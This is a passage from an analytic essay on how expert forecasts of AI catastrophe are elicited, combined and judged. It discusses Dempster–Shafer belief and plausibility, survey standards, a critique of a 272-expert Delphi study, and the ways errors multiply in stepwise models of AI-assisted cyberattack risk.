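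Conciliation also does not specify where the middle is. The average of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%, while the geometric mean of the odds is about 1.7%. Moving to 10% would multiply the sceptic's estimate by more than 80 but only halve the worried expert's. Splitting the difference could thus favour either side, depending on the scale used.

It is also unclear whether the two groups are peers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and domain experts had similar accuracy overall. That is a reason to treat them as equals, but the experts did better on AI. Superforecasters can answer that people who already fear AI are more likely to become experts on its dangers. Each side can therefore give a reason to trust itself more, but neither reason shows how much more.

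The philosopher Adam Elga argues for giving a peer's opinion the same weight as one's own. He accepts, though, that opponents in a deep dispute may not regard each other as peers, because each thinks the other is wrong about many related questions. This fits the sceptics and the worried group, who also disagree about what goals AI systems will develop and how well society will respond to danger. But if disagreement on related questions were enough to dismiss someone, the people with the most mistaken views could most easily justify ignoring everyone else.

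These views are about how the people who disagree should respond to each other. A government official who consults those people is in a different position. An official who has no considered view of their own has none to defend, and should give both estimates some weight unless they can show that one group is better at this kind of question.

### What a median hides

Suppose all 11 members of a panel put the chance of catastrophe at 3%. On another panel, five people say 0.1%, one says 3% and five say 30%. Both panels have a median of 3%, but the first has a mean of 3% and the second a mean of 14%. Replacing the second panel's one moderate member with another sceptic would lower its median to 0.1%, while choosing another worried expert instead would raise it to 30%.

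The 2023 collaboration was almost as divided. At the end, the sceptics' estimates ran from 0.0001% to 2% and the worried group's from 2.4% to 55%. The median of all 22 was therefore 2.2%, halfway between the sceptics' highest estimate and the worried group's lowest. The mean was about 12%. A reader given only the median would not know that the two groups' estimates did not overlap.

The difference can also affect what a government should do next. The precaution in the earlier example costs 1 unit and could prevent a loss of 100. Everyone on the unanimous panel thinks it is worth buying, but the five sceptics on the divided panel would not buy it, because they expect to lose only 0.1 units without it. If a government thinks the two camps are equally likely to be right, it should buy the precaution, but first it should be willing to pay up to 0.45 units to find out which camp is right. Research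 into the causes of a disagreement can therefore be worth paying for even when the two panels have the same median.

### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

A single person's probability can hide as much as a panel's median. Someone who says 25% may have strong evidence on both sides or hardly any evidence at all. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that uncertainty about AI catastrophe comes mostly from ignorance, and that probability is better suited to uncertainty that comes from randomness. He proposes asking experts for more than one number.

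Lohn imagines a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. There are three reasonable answers to the question of how strongly to expect a star:

- **Belief** measures the evidence for a star. One side out of six certainly has one, so belief is 1/6, or 17%.
- **Plausibility** is whatever the evidence against a star does not rule out. Four sides have or could have stars, so plausibility is 4/6, or 67%.
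- **Probability**, if the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, is 1/3, or 33%.

An expert on AI can express the same distinctions with three numbers that add up to 1. They are certainty that there will be a catastrophe (*C*), certainty that there won't (*N*) and ignorance (*I*). Belief in catastrophe is *C*, and plausibility is *C* + *I*. Lohn calculates probability from the evidence on each side and leaves the ignorance out:

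*p* = *C* / (*C* + *N*)

Two experts can give the same probability of catastrophe while claiming to know very different amounts. Suppose each expert gives three numbers that add up to 1, for the evidence that points to catastrophe, the evidence against it, and what is unknown. A die with one side marked "catastrophe", two marked "no catastrophe" and three hidden would be [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. The probability is the first number divided by the sum of the first two, so it is 25% for an expert who gives [0.25, 0.75, 0] and also for one who gives [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. The plausibility of catastrophe, which is the first number plus the third, is 25% for the first expert and 99.7% for the second. The first expert claims to know everything relevant, like someone who can see every side of the die before rolling it, while the second admits to knowing almost nothing.

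Lohn applies this to the starting medians of the 2023 collaboration. Sceptics with the numbers [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] would give a catastrophe a probability of 0.1%, and worried participants with [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] would give it 25%. Both groups would see equally little evidence for a catastrophe and would disagree only about the evidence against one. Nobody asked the participants for these numbers, and Lohn thinks the participants' arguments point to real differences in belief as well. Two extra questions, about the strength of the evidence for and against a catastrophe, would have helped to show where they disagreed.

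### Combining experts who conflict

Lohn also shows how to combine two experts' numbers using rules from Dempster–Shafer theory. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and 85% certain there won't be one, while the other is 20% certain of catastrophe and 80% certain there won't be one. Their numbers are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0], where the final zero means that neither expert leaves any belief unassigned.

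The experts agree on catastrophe to the degree 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, and on no catastrophe to the degree 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The rest is conflict:

0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29

Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up what remains, so belief in catastrophe becomes 0.03 / 0.71 = 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives 0.03 for catastrophe, 0.68 for no catastrophe and 0.29 for ignorance.

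The results change again if the analyst treats the experts' remaining 85% and 80% as ignorance, or assumes that each expert is 30% reliable.

| How the analyst treats the experts' numbers | Rule | Belief in catastrophe | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The remainder is certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| The remainder is certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| As above, but each expert is 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
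| As above, but each expert is 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
| The remainder is ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |

Both rules assume the experts have independent evidence. For experts who have read the same papers, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which is similar to averaging. With 30% reliability, it gives a belief of 5.2%, between the two experts' figures of 4.5% and 6%.

### Objections to the three numbers

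Dempster's rule can give absurd results when experts strongly disagree. In an example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% certain that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour a 1% chance. Another is 99% certain of concussion and also gives a tumour 1%. The tumour is the only diagnosis that neither doctor rules out, so Dempster's rule, which discards the conflict, gives it a probability of 100%. Yager's rule instead assigns 99.99% to ignorance, which is more sensible but gives the patient almost no information.

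The same problem arises when combining the forecasts of the sceptics and the worried group, whose final medians were 0.12% and 20%. If the rest of each forecast counts as belief that there will be no catastrophe, Dempster's rule combines them into 0.03%, a quarter of the sceptics' own figure. The rule treats any forecast below 50% as evidence against catastrophe, so adding the worried group's 20% lowers the estimate. If the rest of each forecast counts as ignorance instead, the same two medians give a belief of 20% and a plausibility of 100%. Lohn acknowledges that having several rules with strange and varied results is an important shortcoming.

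The strength of evidence is also no easier to judge correctly than a probability. Lohn notes that the new numbers could be less accurate, since forecasters have had more practice with probabilities, but says the main aim is to understand and communicate risk better.

A government would still need a way to turn the three numbers into a decision. For the expert who gave [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], belief in catastrophe is 0.1% and plausibility is 99.7%. If the government bought the precaution only when the risk was above 1%, it would buy it based on plausibility but not based on belief. Lohn's formula gives a probability of 25%, while dividing the ignorance equally between the two outcomes gives about 50%.

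Lohn suggests that an alarmingly high plausibility of catastrophe could motivate stronger action. But plausibility is high for anything that people know little about, and for this expert the plausibility of no catastrophe is even higher, at 99.9%. An official who acts on the plausibility of catastrophe alone is giving priority to the worst case. That may be reasonable when extinction is possible, but the choice depends on the official's attitude to risk and can't be derived from the expert's three numbers.

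## Standards for surveys and elicitations of AI risk

An expert's answer is only as good as the procedure that produced it, whether the expert gives one number or Lohn's three. In 1991 Roger Cooke, who developed the scoring method based on seed questions, proposed four principles for such procedures:

- **Scrutiny:** reviewers can see the data and the method, and can reproduce the result.
- **Empirical control:** the organisers test the experts' answers against facts.
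- **Neutrality:** the way of scoring and combining answers encourages experts to say what they believe.
- **Fairness:** the organisers don't decide which experts are best before seeing how they perform.

Giving a forecast double weight because the forecaster won a Turing Award would violate fairness. Hanea and colleagues likewise advise against weighting experts by anything except their performance on similar tasks. Answers can be scrutinized without being publicly attributed to individuals. People who use Cooke's method normally publish the experts' names but not who gave which answer, and keep that record for reviewers.

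Detailed guidance has existed for decades. *Eliciting and Analyzing Expert Judgment*, a 1990 handbook by Meyer and Booker for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, defines expert judgement as both the experts' answers and the thinking behind them. The European Food Safety Authority issued guidance in 2014, which Hanea and colleagues cite as one of the few works to compare elicitation protocols directly. They also cite it to support telling experts beforehand why a study matters and how the organisers will combine the answers. They add that the people who analyse the answers and lead the discussion should preferably have no stake in the decision, and that experts who help write the questions should not answer them.

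### Nine requirements

These principles, and the ways in which surveys of AI risk have gone wrong, suggest nine requirements.

| What organisers should do | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|
| State how they chose the experts, how many they asked and how many answered | A panel that leans towards one conclusion from the start |
| Test the wording on people like the panelists | Averaging answers to different questions |
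| Collect private answers before any discussion | Deference to whoever speaks first |
| Record each expert's reasons and sources | Counting one argument many times |
| Include seed questions | Trusting experts who are confident but inaccurate |
| Ask for full distributions | Hiding uncertainty behind a single number |
| Fix the combining rule before seeing the answers | Picking the rule that gives a preferred result |
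| Declare the interests of organisers, funders and experts | Motives that readers cannot allow for |
| Publish the anonymised answers | Mistakes that nobody outside the project can find |

An organiser who chooses the combining rule after seeing the forecasts could pick whichever rule gives the result they prefer. The five forecasts pooled earlier give 11.6% under one rule and 5% under another, and either choice can be defended.

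Requests for full distributions need some adapting for yes-or-no events such as extinction. An expert can give a range for the cost of the next flood, but a 3% chance of extinction is already the whole distribution for that event. The organiser can learn more by asking for the probabilities of several levels of harm by several dates.

Any survey can meet eight of these requirements, and most take few resources. The exception is the requirement to use seed questions. Hanea and colleagues want these to have the same format as the target question, require the same kind of thinking and cover every specialism on the panel. An organiser could ask in September how many deaths a database of AI incidents will record by December, or how much a country's banks will report losing to AI-assisted fraud that year. Organisers could use the answers to identify experts whose ranges are too narrow, but not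 to determine who is right about an unprecedented catastrophe.

Neutrality is also harder to achieve in questions about AI catastrophe, because organisers can't use scores to reward honest answers about 2100. They have to rely mostly on anonymity and on giving experts no reason to exaggerate.

### The Delphi study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) shows how these requirements work in practice. The study surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks, ranging from discrimination and fraud to AI that pursues its own goals. The press later reported its figure of 21.5% for catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities.

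The experts answered online in September 2025. They could revise their answers in October and November, after seeing anonymous comments and charts of the group's answers. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds. They rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", included more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, and the global collapse of democracy. Experts did this once for "business as usual", in which governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

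| Risk | Mean chance of catastrophic harm, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, the mean was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed at 5% or more. The experts considered AI users and the public most vulnerable to these risks, and governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI most responsible for reducing them.

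### How the study measures up

| Requirement | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Selection of experts | Partly | Clear entry rules, but no response rate for about 40% of the panel |
| Tested wording | Partly | Six people tried the survey, but problems remained |
| Private first answers | Yes | Everyone answered alone online |
| Reasons and sources | Partly | Written reasons were optional |
| Seed questions | No | None |
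| Full distributions | Yes | Experts gave a probability for each level of harm |
| Combining rule | Mostly | Simple averages, but two definitions of consensus |
| Declared interests | Partly | Little about individual panelists |
| Published data | Yes | Anyone can download the data |

Participants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. The organisers tracked invitations to 826 people, of whom 163 (20%) completed the survey. The rest of the panel volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers may be more worried than other experts, and that people may be especially worried about the risks they specialise in.

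During the pilot, six experts thought aloud as they filled in the survey. The organisers then raised the threshold for a catastrophic financial loss from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. But the level below still ends at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion falls between the two levels.

AI welfare was one of the 24 risks, but the scale had no column for harm to AI systems, so the organisers told experts to adapt the one on human rights. Many found this difficult. Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their main figures and warned against reading its low ratings as a judgement that it is unimportant. But they counted it when they reported that all 24 risks stayed at 5% or more.

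The survey was also very long. Each risk required two distributions of harm and 28 ratings of who is vulnerable or responsible. Experts claimed to know about an average of 8.4 risks, so rating them all would have taken about 250 answers. Hanea and colleagues cite advice that 20 questions a day is reasonable. Other organisers have asked many more, and nobody has measured how much this lowers the quality of the answers, but experts who face 250 questions are unlikely to think hard about each one.

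In later rounds, experts could read one another's comments beneath a summary written by a language model. The summaries saved time, but one that overemphasized one side's arguments could push the whole panel in the same direction.

The published averages don't show how widely the experts disagreed. For dangerous capabilities, the mean was 21.5%, with a 95% interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. This interval measures uncertainty about the average opinion of experts like these, not about the risk. If all 120 people who claimed expertise answered, its width implies a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points among individual answers. Because no answer can be below zero, that spread suggests that many experts answered well below 21.5% and some far above it.

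Saeri and colleagues define consensus inconsistently for the ratings of vulnerability and responsibility. Their main text requires more than 60% of experts to choose the median rating, while their supplement requires more than 50%. This does not affect the probabilities of catastrophe, but publishing the rule in advance would prevent this kind of inconsistency.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, and two of the paper's 188 authors work for the bank. According to the funding statement, the bank did not influence the data or the analysis. Many panelists are named as authors, so readers can look up their employers, but the declaration says only that some panelists may have commercial or policy interests.

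### Do the answers fit together?

A reader who sees 18 risks with at least a 10% chance of catastrophe may conclude that a catastrophe is almost certain. If each of the 18 had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

If the 18 catastrophes always happened together, the chance of at least one would be only 10%. With the study's actual figures, the minimum is 21.5%, because that is the chance of the most likely catastrophe. The total could also be higher than 85% if the catastrophes tended to occur instead of one another.

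Saeri and colleagues warn that they did not ask experts for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and that the outcomes are probably correlated. Their categories also overlap. If an AI system helped someone make a biological weapon, experts could count the resulting attack under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The panel's answers therefore probably imply a chance of at least one catastrophe below 85%, but nobody can say how far below.

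LEAP's ninth survey wave offers a comparison. Its median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. If the yearly chance stays constant over the 24.5 years from mid-2026, the chance by the start of 2031 is

1 − 0.38^(4.5/24.5) ≈ 16%

It would be lower if the experts expected the danger to grow. The two studies measured different things, so their results need not contradict each other, even though 50 deaths are far more likely than a million and 16% is below even the Delphi study's minimum of 21.5%.

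| | Delphi study | LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | More than 1 million | At least 50 |
| Financial threshold | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Other harms that count | Seven kinds, including loss of privacy, rights or democracy | None |
| Figure reported | Mean | Median |

Unlike LEAP, the Delphi study would count a case where AI helped a government end democracy worldwide without killing anyone. The Delphi study may also count slow losses, because its scale leaves unclear whether $100 billion refers to one event, one year or all five years. One panelist wrote that it would be hard to keep the cost of AI discrimination below $20 billion a year, which adds up to $100 billion over five years. Some very high answers probably also raised the study's means.

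These differences are large enough to explain the gap, so the figures are not evidence that the panels disagree. The fairest comparison may be with the Delphi study's mean of 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, which would mostly cause deaths and financial losses. The interval around that mean, 15.1% to 27.5%, includes LEAP's 16%. Some tension remains, because the Delphi experts were considering only one kind of risk and a much higher number of deaths.

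Saeri and colleagues describe their results as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". That is a weak test for a probability of 10%, which is within an order of magnitude of anything from 1% to 100%. Asking each expert one more question, about the chance of at least one catastrophe of any kind, would have been more useful.

### Asking experts about single steps

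An organiser can also ask about the steps that would lead to a disaster instead of the disaster itself. In December 2025, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a way of doing this, which they have tested mainly on cyberattacks:

1. Choose a few representative scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack.
2. Break each scenario down into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that each step succeeds and the damage from a successful attack.
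3. Estimate these numbers for attackers without AI, using past cases where possible.
4. Choose tests of AI ability that are relevant to each step.
5. Ask experts how the numbers would change if attackers had an AI system that could pass tests of a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers by simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and calculates the total damage.

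Experts are typically told the hardest programming task that an AI system can reliably solve, then estimate how likely a criminal group with that system would be to succeed in developing a certain kind of malware. They follow the IDEA protocol. A single scenario can take them up to a month of part-time work, so Murray and colleagues also tried using language models to simulate experts.

This approach lets specialists answer only the questions in their own field. A malware expert can answer the question about malware without having to predict how governments will respond to AI. If two experts disagree about the total risk, the model also shows which step they disagree about.

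Researchers can test some of the steps. For example, they can give novice hackers a task with and without AI and compare the results with the experts' predictions. Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions before such studies begin. Those predictions would work like seed questions and be much closer to the target question than questions about general AI progress.

In a small test of whether a reviewer reads the estimates critically, three of twelve probabilities and the reasons for them were changed before the estimates were sent to a cybersecurity expert. The expert objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved one person, and detecting a false estimate is easier than producing an accurate one.

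### How errors multiply along a chain

To get the chance that a whole attack succeeds, the analyst multiplies the probabilities of the steps. Suppose 40 criminal groups each make 25 attempts a year at an attack with five steps. Each step has a 50% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, and a completed attack causes $2 million in damage:

40 × 25 × 0.5⁵ × $2 million ≈ $63 million a year

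Now suppose the experts overestimate all eight numbers by a fifth. They give 48 groups, 30 attempts, 60% for each step and $2.4 million in damage. None of these errors looks serious, but the estimate becomes

48 × 30 × 0.6⁵ × $2.4 million ≈ $269 million a year

which is more than four times too high. If the errors were independent and equally likely to go in either direction, they would partly cancel, and the result would typically be off by a factor of about 1.7. Breaking a question into steps therefore helps most when experts' errors on different steps have different causes. An expert who exaggerates what AI can do will probably exaggerate it at every step.

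Treating the steps as independent can cause a large error in the other direction. Suppose an AI system is equally likely to be good or bad at hacking. If it is good, each of the five steps has a 90% chance of success, and if it is bad, each has a 10% chance. Asked about any one step alone, an expert should say 50%. Multiplying five of those answers gives 3%. But the real chance that all five succeed is

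0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 30%

Experts can avoid this error by assuming at each step that the earlier ones have succeeded. Success at the first step suggests that the system is good at hacking, so the chance of success at the second is 82%, not 50%. Murray and colleagues ask for such estimates, but they don't model the link between the success rate and the number of attackers, even though easier attacks would probably attract more people.

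### Doubts from the workshop on risk modelling

Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop where 22 specialists discussed the weaknesses of such models. Malcolm Murray and another developer of the December 2025 method are co-authors, so some of the criticism comes from people who want risk modelling to succeed.

They think it is rarely justified to assume independence, since an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection. But modelling every correlation quickly becomes impractical. Five numbers have 10 pairs that could be correlated and ten numbers have 45, and experts would have to estimate most of those correlations with little data.

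A model also covers only the scenarios chosen for it. Murray and colleagues model a small selection of the 560 combinations of attacker, target and method that their example categories allow. Workshop participants suggested that many current methods may therefore produce lower bounds on the risk. That is true only if the estimates for the chosen scenarios are not overestimates, and the example of the criminal groups shows how easily they can be too high. A regulator deciding whether a system is safe enough needs an upper bound, which these models do not provide.

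Participants were sceptical about adding more detail. Splitting a scenario into smaller steps can make each one easier to judge, but it also creates more numbers to guess. The result may look more accurate without being so. Murray and colleagues point out that experts who estimate very narrow steps may each imagine a different attack, so their combined answers may describe no attack that could actually happen.

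The main difficulty is that nobody can compare these models with the catastrophes they are meant to predict. Analysts can change one input at a time and see how much the result moves, which shows where better evidence would help most. They can also list the model's assumptions and check them as new information arrives. A model can pass these checks and still be wrong, for instance if it leaves out the most dangerous scenario.

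Risk models are also least developed where evidence is scarcest. Cybersecurity specialists share a detailed public catalogue of the steps attackers take, but there is no equivalent for an AI system escaping human control, and no baseline without AI to start from. Experts could still estimate the steps of such a scenario, but they would first have to agree on the steps.

### Standards when a decision cannot wait

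Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can show a risk model is valid without comparing it with outcomes, but that people build such models to prevent those outcomes. If governments insisted on validated forecasts, they could never use a forecast of AI catastrophe.

Some decisions don't need an accurate forecast. Suppose a panel puts the chance of a disaster at 10%, but the true figure could be up to five times lower or higher, from 2% to 50%. The precaution in the earlier example is worth buying if the chance is above 1%, so it makes sense anywhere in that range. If it cost five times as much, it would be worth buying only above 5%, and the panel's estimate would be too imprecise to show whether to buy it.

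Rankings can also be useful when the numbers behind them are unreliable. Two models might give very different figures for annual damage but agree on which of three safeguards would prevent the most. That agreement can help a government decide where to spend first. But some rankings rest on tiny differences. On the Delphi study's five-point severity scale, the top three risks all scored 3.49 and the fifth scored 3.44, so their order means very little.

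The case against using weak evidence is that people can give a number more authority than it deserves. Saeri and colleagues write that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable" under many frameworks for governing risk, and cite guidelines on dam safety. Engineers who assess a dam can draw on flood records and a tested understanding of how dams fail, while the Delphi study relies only on its experts' opinions. Saeri and colleagues also call 10% a descriptive reference level and warn that small changes to the scale could move a risk across it. Their study is a reasonable basis for deciding which dangers to investigate first, but a poor one for declaring that AI has crossed a safety limit designed for dams.

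Avoiding numbers would not make the evidence stronger. An official who calls a risk "significant" may be relying on the same guesses, and nobody can tell later whether the official was right. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no rise occurs, its developers know something needs correcting. Organisers can keep estimates checkable without overstating their accuracy, for example by writing "about one in five" instead of 21.5% and showing how widely the answers varied.

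A survey that has to be finished in two weeks can still test its wording on a few people, collect private answers and report how many experts declined to take part, so urgency is a poor excuse for skipping these requirements. Seed questions and detailed risk models take longer, and the case for requiring them grows with the stakes. A hurried survey might be enough to justify making companies report accidents, since a government can easily repeal that rule. The government should have better evidence before it bans a technology for a long time or allows the release of a system that nobody could recall. Reassuring results need the same caution, because a low estimate from an untested panel is no better founded than a high one.

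Officials who act on weak evidence can also decide in advance what would make them review their decision. Workshop participants generally preferred to update risk models when the evidence changes, such as after a much more capable AI system is released or a new kind of attack appears, and not only on fixed dates. A government could set the same kind of conditions for reviewing a policy based on expert opinion, and ask the panel to name them when it gives its forecasts.
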